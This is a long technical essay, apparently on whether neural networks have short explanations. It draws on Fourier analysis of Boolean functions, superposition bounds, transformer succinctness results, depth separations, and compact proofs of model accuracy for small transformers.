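Their proof fixes most of the input bits at random. By Johan Håstad's switching lemma, an OR of short ANDs then very probably becomes a shallow decision tree. Such a tree is equivalent to an AND of short ORs, so it can merge with the next layer. Repeating this for each layer leaves only a shallow tree, whose degree is at most its depth. A parity of very many bits would still have many free bits at that point, so the original function can't have had much weight on such parities.

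If the depth d is constant and the size s is polynomial in n, t only needs to be a power of log n. But with the original constants, the bound guarantees only that a circuit of a million gates and depth 3 has 99% of its weight below degree 170 million, which is no restriction unless the input has more than 170 million bits. Avishay Tal later proved a nearly optimal bound, showing that the weight above degree t falls exponentially in t/(c log s)^(d−1) for some constant c.

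Low degree also allows more than polynomially many terms. Mansour conjectured that, for an OR of t ANDs, t^(O(log(1/ε))) terms account for all but a fraction ε of the weight. His conjecture would follow from Friedgut and Kalai's, and Paraashar and Saurabh describe it as open too.

Threshold gates need a different argument, based on noise. Suppose we flip each input bit independently with probability δ. The probability that the output changes is

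½ Σ f̂(S)² (1 − (1 − 2δ)^|S|).

A set of at least 1/δ bits contributes at least 0.43 times its weight to this sum. So if noise rarely changes the output, little of the weight is on large sets. Yuval Peres proved that for a single threshold gate, whatever its weights, the probability of a change is at most a constant times √δ. At δ = 0.01, this probability is about 6% for the majority of many bits and practically 50% for the parity of 1,001 bits. Peres's bound implies that a threshold gate's Fourier weight above degree t is at most of order 1/√t. *On Boolean PCSPs with Polynomial Threshold Polymorphisms* (2025) uses the same connection between noise and Fourier weight for gates that compare a polynomial of bounded degree with a threshold.

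The output of a function of m threshold gates can change only if at least one of the gates changes, so the probability of a change is at most of order m√δ, and the weight above degree t is at most of order m/√t. The dependence on m is much milder for some combinations. Daniel Kane proved that the AND of m threshold gates on n bits has average sensitivity at most of order √(n log m). But for normally distributed inputs, *Fooling Thresholds of Halfspaces* (2026) constructs functions that output 1 when at least k of m threshold gates do, and whose boundary has an area at least proportional to k. This area determines how often slight noise changes the output, and grows in proportion to m when k = m/2.

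The bound m/√t becomes useless when m reaches √n, because t cannot exceed n. Circuits in TC0 may have far more gates than that, and no similar guarantee can hold for them, because parity is in TC0 and has all its weight at degree n. Parity is still as sparse as a function can be, but other functions in TC0 are neither low-degree nor sparse. If TC0 contains secure pseudorandom functions, they have no noticeable Fourier coefficients. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin found a fast algorithm that locates any such coefficient by querying the function. A truly random function has none, so the algorithm would distinguish a pseudorandom function that had one from a random function.

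### The flat spectrum of inner product

The inner product mod 2 is an explicit example. For one pair of bits, the AND in sign notation is

½(1 + x + y − xy).

The inner product of two ten-bit strings is the product of ten such factors. Multiplying them out gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 parities, one for each subset of the 20 input bits. Each coefficient is 1/1024 or −1/1024, so the weight is spread evenly. The best approximation with a thousand terms captures about 0.1% of the weight, and capturing half takes 524,288 terms.

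Sparse sums of parities approximate a random function on 20 bits slightly better than they approximate inner product. The random function's coefficients vary in size by chance, and its thousand largest capture about 1.2% of the weight. By this measure, inner product is harder to explain than a typical function, which has no description shorter than a million bits. Yet inner product can be described in one sentence and computed with 21 threshold gates.

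The sum must still be long even if only its sign has to match the inner product f. Let p be a sum of k parities χ_S with weights w_S, and suppose its sign equals f on every input. Then p·f = |p|, so the average of |p| is the sum of w_S f̂(S), which is at most 1/1024 times the sum of the |w_S|. Each w_S is the average of p·χ_S, so no |w_S| exceeds the average of |p|. The sum of the |w_S| is therefore at most k times the average of |p|, which gives k ≥ 1,024. For two strings of 100 bits, the same argument gives k ≥ 2¹⁰⁰, while 201 threshold gates are enough to compute f.

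This proves that some functions with small circuits need extremely long sums of parities, whether we approximate the function by the sum or read off its sign. Such functions may still have short explanations in other languages, and we have to work out separately what a flat spectrum implies for each one. For example, a parity decision tree can query the parity of any set of input bits at each step, instead of a single bit. It can compute inner product in 11 queries by reading the ten bits of x and then querying the parity of the bits of y at the positions where x has a 1.

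*Parity Decision Trees of Depth O(4ᵈ log‖f̂‖₁) for Boolean Functions* (2026) gives a more general version of this result. If a function is a quadratic polynomial mod 2 and the absolute values of its Fourier coefficients sum to 2ʳ, it has a parity decision tree of depth at most r + 1. For inner product on 20 bits, r is 10.

The spectrum also gives a nearly matching lower bound here. Paraashar and Saurabh cite a theorem that a function's Fourier entropy is at most twice the average number of questions in any parity decision tree for that function. The Fourier entropy of inner product is 20 bits, so any parity decision tree for it uses at least ten questions on average.

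### Low degree and influential bits

A language model's output is often a number, such as the probability of a particular answer, rather than a yes or no. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if a function with values in a bounded range has low degree and is not nearly constant, some single input bit has a substantial influence on it. They were interested in quantum algorithms, where the probability of answering yes after T queries to the input is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits.

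Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, proved this in November with an AI research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. For numerical functions, the influence of a bit is the average of ((f(x) − f(x′))/2)², where x′ is x with that bit flipped. If f has degree at most d and takes values between −1 and 1, some bit has influence at least

c · Var(f)^(5/2) / d⁶,

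where c is about 0.00008. The number of input bits does not appear in the bound. The best earlier bounds for functions of this kind shrank exponentially as d grew, although for functions with only two values the conjecture already followed from older results on decision trees.

The proof generalises the certificates that explain single decisions. A fractional certificate for an input x gives each bit a non-negative weight, such that changing x to any other input y changes f by at most the total weight of the bits that differ. The size of the certificate is the sum of all the weights. Avantika Agarwal and Shalev Ben-David had already shown that a bounded function of degree d has a certificate of size O(d²) at every input.

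*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) explains how low-cost certificates force a bit to be influential. By Turturean's inequality, any function with outputs 0 and 1 has a bit with influence at least 4A₁A₀, where A₁ is the average of 1/cost over all inputs, counting inputs with output 0 as zero, and A₀ is the same with the outputs exchanged. To apply this to a numerical function f, we consider whether f(x) exceeds some level t. Dividing the prices in a certificate for f by |f(x) − t| gives a certificate for this yes-or-no function. The cost becomes very large where f(x) is close to t, which would make an inequality based on the largest cost useless, but these inputs contribute little to an average of 1/cost.

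The theorem leads to a decision tree that approximates f on most inputs. The tree reads the most influential bit, substitutes its value into f, and repeats this with the function that remains, until the variance is small. For a polynomial with values between 0 and 1, the total influence of all the bits is at most d at the start. Reading a bit lowers the expected total for the remaining function by exactly that bit's influence. As long as the variance is not small, the theorem guarantees that this reduction is substantial, so the process has to stop soon. Once the variance is small, the remaining function is close to its average on nearly all inputs, and the tree outputs that average. Turturean calculates that

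(2d)⁸ / (ε¹⁴δ⁸)

questions are enough to be within ε of the true value on all but a fraction δ of inputs.

This number is polynomial in d and independent of n, but it is about 7 × 10²⁶ even for d = 2 and ε = δ = 0.1, so the theorem is useful only for enormous inputs. Better bounds followed quickly. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) considers yes-or-no functions defined on a fraction δ of all inputs. If a quantum algorithm computes such a function with Q queries, a decision tree with O(Q⁶/(εδ)²) questions is right on all but a fraction ε of those inputs. For Q = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1, that is 6,400 times an unspecified constant.

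Even a shallow tree can be a long explanation. For a random table on 20 bits, a tree tests at most 20 bits on any input but needs more than 100,000 leaves.

The bound must also weaken as the degree grows. Turturean cites the majority of n bits, which has variance 1 although no bit has influence above 1/√n. The best exponents are unknown. "Most inputs" means most bit strings when all strings are equally likely. *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) had shown that the conjecture is equivalent to versions in which each bit is 1 with some other fixed probability, so those now hold as well. None of these versions covers ordinary text, where the bits depend heavily on one another.

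Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the theorem rules out large quantum savings in queries only for yes-or-no questions about random inputs, where few researchers expected any. It does not affect Shor's factoring algorithm, whose inputs have a periodic structure. Blanc and colleagues add that the corresponding statement for search problems is false.

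### Spectra of language models

Researchers can estimate a language model's Fourier expansion for a single prompt, but no one can compute it over all possible texts. *SPEX* (Spectral Explainer, 2025) divides the prompt into n parts, such as words or documents, and masks some of them. The function being expanded takes each pattern of masked and unmasked parts as an n-bit input and returns a number taken from the model's output.

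The paper gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", which has six words and therefore 64 masking patterns. Masking "never" turns the praise into criticism, but masking "fails" as well removes the criticism. The combined effect of masking both words differs from the sum of their separate effects, and a term of degree two can represent that difference.

A prompt with 1,000 parts has 2^1,000 patterns and 499,500 pairs of parts, so trying everything is impossible. SPEX assumes that almost all coefficients are close to zero and that the large ones belong to small sets, an assumption the paper supports with experiments on trained models. It chooses the masks so that a decoding method like those used for error-correcting codes can pick out the large coefficients. This works for prompts with up to about 1,000 parts but requires running the model tens of thousands of times.

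*ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces the number of model runs needed by using the fact that important interactions among several parts usually come with important interactions among fewer of those parts. It fits a series of small decision trees to the model's outputs on masked prompts, then extracts the interactions from the trees. According to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), ProxySPEX needs a tenth as many runs as SPEX and is about as faithful, meaning that it reproduces the model's outputs on masked prompts about equally well. On HotPotQA, a dataset of questions whose answers combine facts from several documents, SPEX was 20% more faithful than methods that score each part separately. According to the same evaluation, the human annotations for this dataset are flat lists of words, so they can't be used to confirm that people would understand the interactions SPEX reports.

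The same method can switch off components inside a model instead of words in a prompt. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads (the separate units that make up each attention step) that Llama 3.1 8B uses on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. It compared ProxySPEX with a simpler method that fits only terms of degree one, switching off the five heads each method chose and measuring how far the model's accuracy fell. The simpler method did about as well with 300 evaluations on all 1,024 heads as ProxySPEX did with 500 evaluations on 96 heads in three layers. Interactions seem to matter little for this task, but the comparison may understate what ProxySPEX can do, because its original experiments used 5,000 evaluations for each group of three layers.

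A sparse spectrum of this kind explains how the model responds when parts of one prompt are masked. Another prompt has a different spectrum, and masking a word doesn't show what would happen if another word replaced it. If the prompt asks for someone's date of birth, the largest coefficients may show that the answer depends on the name, but not how the model gets from the name to the date or what date it would give for anyone else.

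### Networks that are readable by construction

Another approach is to train a network that has a short formula from the start. Pavlov (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Synthesis*, builds networks that output the sign of a weighted sum of parities, where every weight is −1, 0 or 1. For example, the majority of three bits is the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃. The formulas were exactly right for all 16 functions of two bits and for ten selected functions each of three and four bits. Ordinary gradient training found the formulas only for two bits, and Pavlov used exhaustive search for three bits and random search for four. In tests with 16 bits, estimating the coefficients of majority from samples gave 72% accuracy. Using the fact that the order of the bits does not matter raised this to 86%.

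*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) presents an algorithm, MACCHIATO, that learns a logical formula from examples and then translates it into a network. MACCHIATO estimates which input bits have the most influence and selects at most K of them. It tabulates the most common output for each setting of those bits, and a standard program for simplifying logic turns the table into a short OR of ANDs. The algorithm then learns a second formula that predicts where the first is wrong and combines the two with an exclusive or, which flips the first formula's output wherever the second outputs 1. It repeats this for up to m rounds.

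The finished formula translates exactly into a ReLU network in which a small group of units computes each AND, OR and exclusive or. The certificate is this correspondence between operations and groups of units. It doesn't extend to individual neurons, and further training may destroy it.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios also bound the error on inputs the algorithm has not seen. Suppose there are B input bits and T examples, and the errors that remain in each round depend on at most log₂ B bits. If the algorithm also identifies the influential bits correctly, then with probability at least 1 − δ a version that uses fresh examples in each round is wrong on at most a fraction of order

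√(m(B + log(m/δ))/T)

of all inputs. In experiments on random functions of a few bits, the method beat conventionally trained networks of the same depth and width in several settings with little data, but lost in others.

The condition on the remaining errors excludes some very simple functions. If the function is the parity of more than K bits, any table on K bits omits at least one relevant bit, so both outputs occur equally often for each setting of the selected bits. The first round can then fit only sampling noise, even though an exclusive or of single bits is an exact formula for the function.

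The choice of operations also determines which functions have short formulas. Inner product is an exclusive or of ANDs, so it has a short formula here despite its flat spectrum. Ghoukasian and Kratsios left out majority as a basic operation because they consider it less natural in everyday language than AND, OR and exclusive or. Razborov proved in 1987 that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and exclusive-or gates need size exponential in a power of n to compute the majority of n bits. A formula for majority in MACCHIATO's format must therefore grow that fast too, while a single threshold gate computes the function.

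## When the network is more compact than its explanation

Translating a trained network into a form that is easier to read can make it much larger. Many researchers aim for a feature graph, in which each node is a property of the input and the edges show which earlier properties determine it. Such a graph can have far more nodes than the network has neurons, though it may still take fewer bits to write down than the weights.

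### Storing features and computing new ones

A feature is a property such as "the text is in French". In the usual theoretical model, a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations, and adds up the directions of the features that are present. A layer of n neurons can fit only n perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. If few features are present at once, later layers can still recover which ones they are, with a small error. Researchers call this superposition. With it, a layer can represent m features using a number of neurons proportional to log m.

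Computing new features takes far more neurons. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) consider a network that receives m features, at most two of them active, and outputs M new ones. Each new feature is the AND of two input features. A task is an ordered list of M different pairs, and a single architecture must handle every such list, with different weights for each. The task's feature graph has m + M nodes, with two edges into each output.

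Two different lists require different outputs on some input, so they can't share the same weights. By the same counting as for truth tables, the weights for almost every list must take at least log₂(number of lists) bits. Reordering the same M pairs alone gives M! lists, so the lower bound is of order M log M bits, regardless of how the network works. If the network has a constant number of layers, with n² weights in each and a constant number of bits per weight, then n must be at least of order √(M log M).

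Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches this bound, with a constant number of layers and on the order of √M · log M neurons per layer. In the simplest case, where each input belongs to only one AND, every AND gets a small random set of neurons. Each of these neurons computes ReLU(x + y − 1) from the AND's two inputs x and y, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The average over the set gives the answer. The sets overlap a little, which adds noise, but a threshold at ½ removes it. An input that belongs to very many ANDs would feed too many neurons, so the construction gives such inputs a reusable random code instead.

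The outputs are exact, so any number of these networks can follow one another without accumulating errors. But if up to v inputs may be active at once, the required width grows by a factor of order v · 2ᵛ · log m. For v = 10, v · 2ᵛ alone is about 10,000.

### A million ANDs

Suppose there are 10,000 input features and a million ANDs. The figures for the construction set its unspecified constants to 1.

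| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Possible pairs of inputs | 49,995,000 |
| Neurons needed with one for each AND | 1,000,000 |
| Lower bound on the weights, in bits | 25.6 million |
| The same bound in 8-bit weights | 3.2 million |
| Smallest width that bound allows with two square layers | about 1,260 neurons |
| Width of each layer in the construction | about 20,000 neurons |
| Weights in each layer of the construction | about 400 million |

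The feature graph has about fifty times as many nodes as a layer of the construction has neurons, but it is the shorter description. Written as a list of a million pairs, the graph takes 25.6 million bits, or about one bit for every sixteen weights in a single layer.

Almost every list needs about 25.6 million bits in any language, because the counting argument applies to feature graphs as well as to weights. Adler and Shavit prove that their construction needs only on the order of M log² M bits for its weights. An explanation of an arbitrary list can therefore be shorter than these weights by a factor of at most order log M. That saving would disappear if someone found a network that reached the lower bound.

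Most of the 25.6 million bits specify the order of the outputs. If the order doesn't matter, 7.1 million bits are enough to say which million pairs are on the list. Features inside a network have no natural numbering, so the smaller figure is probably the relevant one for them. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their strongest bounds depend on the order.

The lower bound also holds when the network makes some errors, but only if the test inputs are chosen carefully. Suppose the set of a million pairs is fixed but their order can vary, and the network is tested on one input per pair, with only those two features active. The bound is then 18.5 million bits for a perfect network and 14.5 million for one that is wrong on a tenth of the tests. But if the test included all 49,995,000 pairs, a network that always output zeros would be right on 98% of them.

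### Regular and modular graphs

These bounds apply to most tasks in a large family, but a particular task may be much easier. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that computes the AND of every pair of m features. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons that read both features in a pair gives the AND of that pair. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, a width of about √m is enough for a fixed error and a fixed number of active features, ignoring logarithmic factors.

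An arbitrary list of about m²/2 ANDs would require a width of at least about m. This bound doesn't apply to "the AND of every pair", because that is a single task with a very short description. Its feature graph has about m²/2 output nodes, but the description doesn't need to list them.

The savings in neurons may appear only at enormous sizes. If the inputs are not in superposition, the width is of order log⁸m/ε² for m features and an error of ε. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that log₂⁸m is about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as using one neuron for each AND.

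Storage is more efficient at practical sizes. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a random code needs for threshold gates to read every pairwise AND from it. When ten of a million features are active, its formulas give about 1,400 to 2,600 dimensions, depending on how the thresholds are set and on whether the expected number of errors must vanish or only the chance of any error. Only the stored vector is small, though, because each of the half a trillion ANDs still has its own gate.

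A graph that isn't completely regular may still be modular. Suppose the million ANDs consist of 1,000 copies of one block, which takes 100 inputs and computes 1,000 ANDs among them, and each copy reads its own selection of the 10,000 features. Describing the block takes about 12,000 bits, and specifying the inputs for all the copies takes 1.3 million. The total is about a nineteenth of the length of an arbitrary list of ANDs. If the network still used 400 million weights in each layer, the explanation could be hundreds of times shorter than the weights.

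Hänni and colleagues also treat Boolean circuits with many layers. Suppose a circuit has m gates in each layer, and at most s of them output 1 at any time. A network of width about m^(2/3)s² and twice the depth can compute the same outputs on nearly all inputs that meet this limit, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Every second layer corrects errors, which would otherwise grow from layer to layer. For a million gates, m^(2/3) is 10,000, so the network no longer has fewer neurons than the circuit has gates once s reaches 10. The network also has at least about m^(4/3) weights in each layer, while a list of the gates takes only on the order of m log m bits. So for large circuits the feature graph again has more nodes than the network has neurons, but takes fewer bits to write down than the weights do.

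### Superposition in trained networks

People designed these networks by hand, and training may produce something different. According to Shi and colleagues, small networks trained on sparse ANDs route the two inputs of an AND to shared neurons, much as in Adler and Shavit's construction. *Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models* compares a hand-built network that recognises valid pairs of first and last names with a trained one, and finds that the trained network only partly uses the same mechanism. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a network trained on all pairwise ANDs learned dense, overlapping circuits even when it had enough neurons for each AND to have its own. A trained network may therefore be harder to interpret than the task requires.

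Whether a network uses superposition also depends on the training objective. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which 50 neurons had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs, few of them active at once. When training minimised the squared error, the network handled half the inputs and ignored the rest, so there was no superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then minimised the fourth power of the error, and the network handled all 100 inputs about equally well. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs.

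A list of which neurons each input used, plus three numbers, was enough to rebuild a close approximation of this network, with 13% higher loss. The list takes less than 3,000 bits, whereas the network has 10,000 weights. This network computes in superposition and still has a description much shorter than its weights, but its task is extremely regular.

A feature graph can also be too long because it includes features the network doesn't use. Hänni and colleagues prove that in a wide enough layer with random weights, for any pair of inputs, some weighted sum of the neurons approximates their AND. A list of every feature that can be read from a layer would therefore include many that don't affect the network's behaviour.

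For language models, arbitrary lists are at least partly realistic, since facts such as dates of birth follow no rule. But nobody has shown how much of a model's computation involves such lists. Adler and Shavit suggest that one might extend their bound to language models by proving that training on differently shuffled versions of a text produces different functions. That result would still apply only to most of the functions an architecture might learn, so the function it learns from ordinary text could be an exception.

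### Small transformers, large formulas and automata

Logical formulas and automata can also explain a model that accepts some strings and rejects others. A finite automaton reads a string from left to right, moves between a fixed set of states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on its final state. A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) specifies what must hold at earlier and later positions, for example that every b comes immediately after an a.

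*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that some transformers are exponentially smaller than any equivalent formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), and doubly exponentially smaller than any equivalent automaton. These transformers use hard attention, which copies information from the single best-matching position instead of averaging over many. The result holds even when each number in the computation has a constant number of bits.

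The transformer in the proof checks an extremely long count. In outline, its input consists of rows of 2ⁿ cells, each containing one binary digit and the cell's column number, written in n bits. The digits in a row form a binary number, and each row must be one more than the row before it. To check a cell, the transformer compares it with the previous cell in the same row and with the most recent cell that has the same column number. Attention can find that cell by matching the n bits of the column number, so a transformer of size polynomial in n can do the whole check. The full proof writes the count as the steps of a Turing machine and turns those steps into tiles that must fit together.

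Counting from all zeros to all ones takes 2^(2ⁿ) rows, so every string the transformer accepts is at least that long. If an automaton accepts at least one string, it accepts one shorter than its number of states, because a longer path visits some state twice, and cutting out the loop leaves a shorter accepted string. An automaton for this task must therefore have more than 2^(2ⁿ) states. The shortest string that satisfies an LTL formula is at most exponentially long in the size of the formula, so an equivalent formula must have size exponential in n. A recurrent network with b bits of memory is an automaton with 2ᵇ states, so it needs at least 2ⁿ bits.

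Conversely, every LTL formula has an equivalent hard-attention transformer that is at most polynomially larger. Bergsträßer and colleagues also show that every such transformer has an equivalent formula of at most exponential size, so the gap is never worse than exponential.

The examples behind these theorems do not undermine explanations of real models. At n = 6, a recurrent network needs at least 64 bits of memory, which is very little, but the shortest string the transformer accepts has more than 10¹⁹ rows. The explanation "always reject" is therefore exactly right for any text a model could read. Even for longer strings, "each row is one more than the last" describes the main check in a few words.

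Automata can be impractically large at realistic input lengths, though. A simpler transformer accepts only one string, the count from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 with one extra symbol and a separator after each number. At n = 20, that string has 23 million symbols, so an automaton needs at least 23 million states. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how automata compare in size with transformers that average over positions, as real ones do. They call the evidence mixed on whether training can find such compact transformers.

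### Flattening a deep network

In a network with one hidden layer, every neuron reads the input directly, so one can understand each neuron without first understanding others. Rewriting a deep network in this form can make it exponentially wider. The inner product of two bit strings is one example, and Matus Telgarsky's sawtooth function is a simpler one for ReLU networks. It starts with

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½),

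which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying T twice gives two such peaks, and applying it k times gives a zigzag with 2ᵏ straight pieces. A network with k hidden layers computes this with two neurons in each layer.

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron adds at most one bend to the output. For k = 20, the zigzag has 1,048,575 bends, so the flattened network needs at least that many neurons, compared with 40 in the deep one. With two hidden layers of w neurons each, the output can have up to (w + 1)² pieces, and about 1,000 neurons in each layer are enough for the same zigzag.

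The problem remains even when errors are allowed. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how Telgarsky turned the idea into a series of classification tasks. Shallow networks with fewer than exponentially many neurons have a constant error rate on these tasks, while deep networks with at most two neurons per layer make no errors. The gap also appears between networks that are both deep. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) notes that for some networks with k² layers, any approximation with k layers must be exponentially wide.

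The sawtooth has a short description, "fold the interval in half k times", but it changes direction so often that training is unlikely to find it. Some functions that vary less rapidly also require a much larger network when the number of layers is reduced. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2024) gives functions of d variables whose slope stays below a constant and whose inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. A network with one hidden layer can't approximate them with an error below 0.05 unless its width or its weights are exponential in d. Far smaller networks can do so with two hidden layers.

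Training does not necessarily find functions like these. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (2019) studies data with a fractal pattern. Deep networks of modest width can classify this data perfectly, while shallow ones need exponential width to do so. When most of the data lies in the finest details of the pattern, gradient training is likely to fail even for a deep network. The paper conjectures that deep networks generally learn a function only if shallower ones can at least roughly approximate it. If so, training rarely produces a deep network with no useful shallow approximation. However, a shallow network that captures the coarse pattern may still need exponential width to reproduce every detail the deep one has learned.

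## Checking a short explanation, and finding one

A short description of a network helps only if someone can confirm that it is correct. Nobody can compare the description with the network on every possible input if the model reads more than a few words, so researchers who work on compact proofs look for ways to check it that take less computation.

### Proving that a small transformer is accurate

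*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) began this line of work with transformers small enough to test on every possible input. Each has one layer, a single attention head and no feedforward network. Its task is to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The researchers trained 151 of these models from different random seeds, and on average they were right on 99.92% of inputs.

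The aim was to prove statements of the form "this model is right on at least a fraction b of all inputs". Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that the result of a certain calculation on the weights of any model of this type never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for the specific model. The general argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

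The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. It gives the exact accuracy, and the researchers estimate that it takes about 2⁴⁷, or 141 trillion, operations. Each number added to the list multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64. For lists of 20 numbers, the same proof would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. At the other extreme, an empty proof shows only that the accuracy is at least zero.

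Anything in between has to use some knowledge of how the model works. These models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a 50 in the list gets about 230,000 times as much attention as a 40.

One proof needs only a little of this. Because attention averages, a mixture of several smaller numbers can't disrupt the model's answer more than the worst of them would alone. The proof therefore only has to test lists with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number (where the model gives its answer) and one other. That leaves at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations. The proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. For lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, the same method gave guarantees of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% in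 under two minutes.

Gross and colleagues devised 102 strategies. All except brute force and the proof just described avoid going through every combination of three numbers, which they can do only by relying on more of the interpretation. For instance, attention hardly depends on the last number in the list, so one can assume the worst about that number once instead of treating each case separately.

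| Proof strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Lists with at most three values | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| No combinations of three | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same with a cruder bound on sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column gives the number of values someone would still have to look up after accepting everything the proof assumes about the model's structure. Brute force assumes nothing, so they would have to look up 64 output scores for each of 2²⁴ inputs. In general, proofs that took less computation left fewer dimensions unexplained. For the same amount of computation, better interpretations gave stronger bounds. Some strategies treat the attention pattern as depending only on the size of the number attended to, and their bounds were stronger for models in which this was closer to the truth. A weak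 bound can therefore be a sign that an interpretation is missing something.

### Errors that pile up

The attention pattern in these models is extremely simple. Its largest component, the preference for large numbers, is about 620 times the size of the next. Ignoring the other components causes only a tiny error, but Gross and colleagues could not prove this with little computation.

The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices, and multiplying them out takes the work that a compact proof should avoid. The alternative is to simplify each matrix separately and bound what is left over. The leftovers look like noise and mostly cancel in the real model, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine unless someone can explain why they cancel. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude above the true error and gave no useful guarantee of accuracy.

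Such errors can multiply more times in deeper networks. If the worst-case bound overstated the error tenfold at each of 20 layers, it could overstate the final error by a factor of 10²⁰. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why random errors don't build up. In that case, even a complete understanding of all the structure in a network would not give a compact proof.

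### Addition as numerical integration

The models that find a maximum have no feedforward layer, the part of a transformer where most of the nonlinear computation happens. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied such a layer in transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had described the layer's inputs and outputs, but had confirmed their description only by running the layer on every pair of numbers.

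The model represents a and b as angles. For each of a few frequencies k, the layer receives the angle k(a + b)/2 as a sine and a cosine, and it has to double this angle because the output depends on k(a + b). Nearly all of the layer's 512 neurons respond mainly to a single frequency. Apart from scale, a neuron with phase φ computes ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] and raises or lowers the score of each possible answer c in proportion to cos(kc + 2φ). The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, and the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

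Adding up a function at evenly spread points is a standard way to approximate an integral. Here the integral, with φ running from −π to π, is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. This replaces hundreds of separate neurons with one formula and a statement about how their phases are spread.

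The scores also contain the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, which is nearly zero for some pairs of numbers. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, and that this second response strengthens the correct answer for exactly those pairs.

To test the interpretation, they bounded the difference between the sum and the integral for all a, b and c. The slope of the curve is never more than 2, so each rectangle's error can be bounded using only its width and position. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of neurons and doesn't require running the model. For the four frequencies of the main model, the upper bounds on the relative error range from 0.48 to 0.70, while the true errors range from 0.03 to 0.05.

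Any bound below 1 shows that the integral accounts for part of what the layer does, but these bounds are 11 to 16 times too high. The cause resembles the one in the attention models. Rectangles that are too dense in one place make up for gaps next to them, and nobody has found a way to prove how much of the error this removes without a lot of computation. The bound also covers only one part of the layer's output and doesn't directly measure the accuracy of the whole model.

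The explanation fits many, but not all, trained models. Of 151 models with different seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. Those 100 models had 358 model-frequency pairs, and in 295 of these the sum was within 10% of the integral. The median bound for those was 0.40, compared with 0.85 from a bound that doesn't use the interpretation.

### Why some true statements probably have no short proof

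Better techniques might tighten these bounds, but there is a general obstacle to proving everything compactly. A single input on which a Boolean circuit outputs 0 is a short proof that the circuit does not output 1 on every input, but no single input can prove that a circuit does output 1 on every input.

Complexity theorists describe this asymmetry with two classes. A problem is in NP if its yes-answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if its no-answers do. The question "Does this circuit always output 1?" is in coNP, and every other problem in coNP can be translated into a question of this form. If every circuit that always outputs 1 had a short proof of this, the question would also be in NP, and so would everything else in coNP, which would make the two classes equal. Most complexity theorists believe that the classes are different. If they are,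 then in any proof system some circuits that always output 1 have no short proof of it.

A neural network can imitate any Boolean circuit, so the same applies to a claim such as "this network never produces a forbidden output". The argument doesn't show which networks are affected, and trained networks may not be among them. It also applies only to exact claims. Running 10,000 random tests is usually enough to estimate average accuracy to within about a percentage point, though it misses very rare failures.

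### Heuristic explanations and surprise

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, concluded from it that provable guarantees for large networks are not a realistic goal. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is the wrong standard because it requires showing that structure is absent. For example, mathematicians cannot prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although they expect it because there is no sign of a pattern that would make zeros more or less common.

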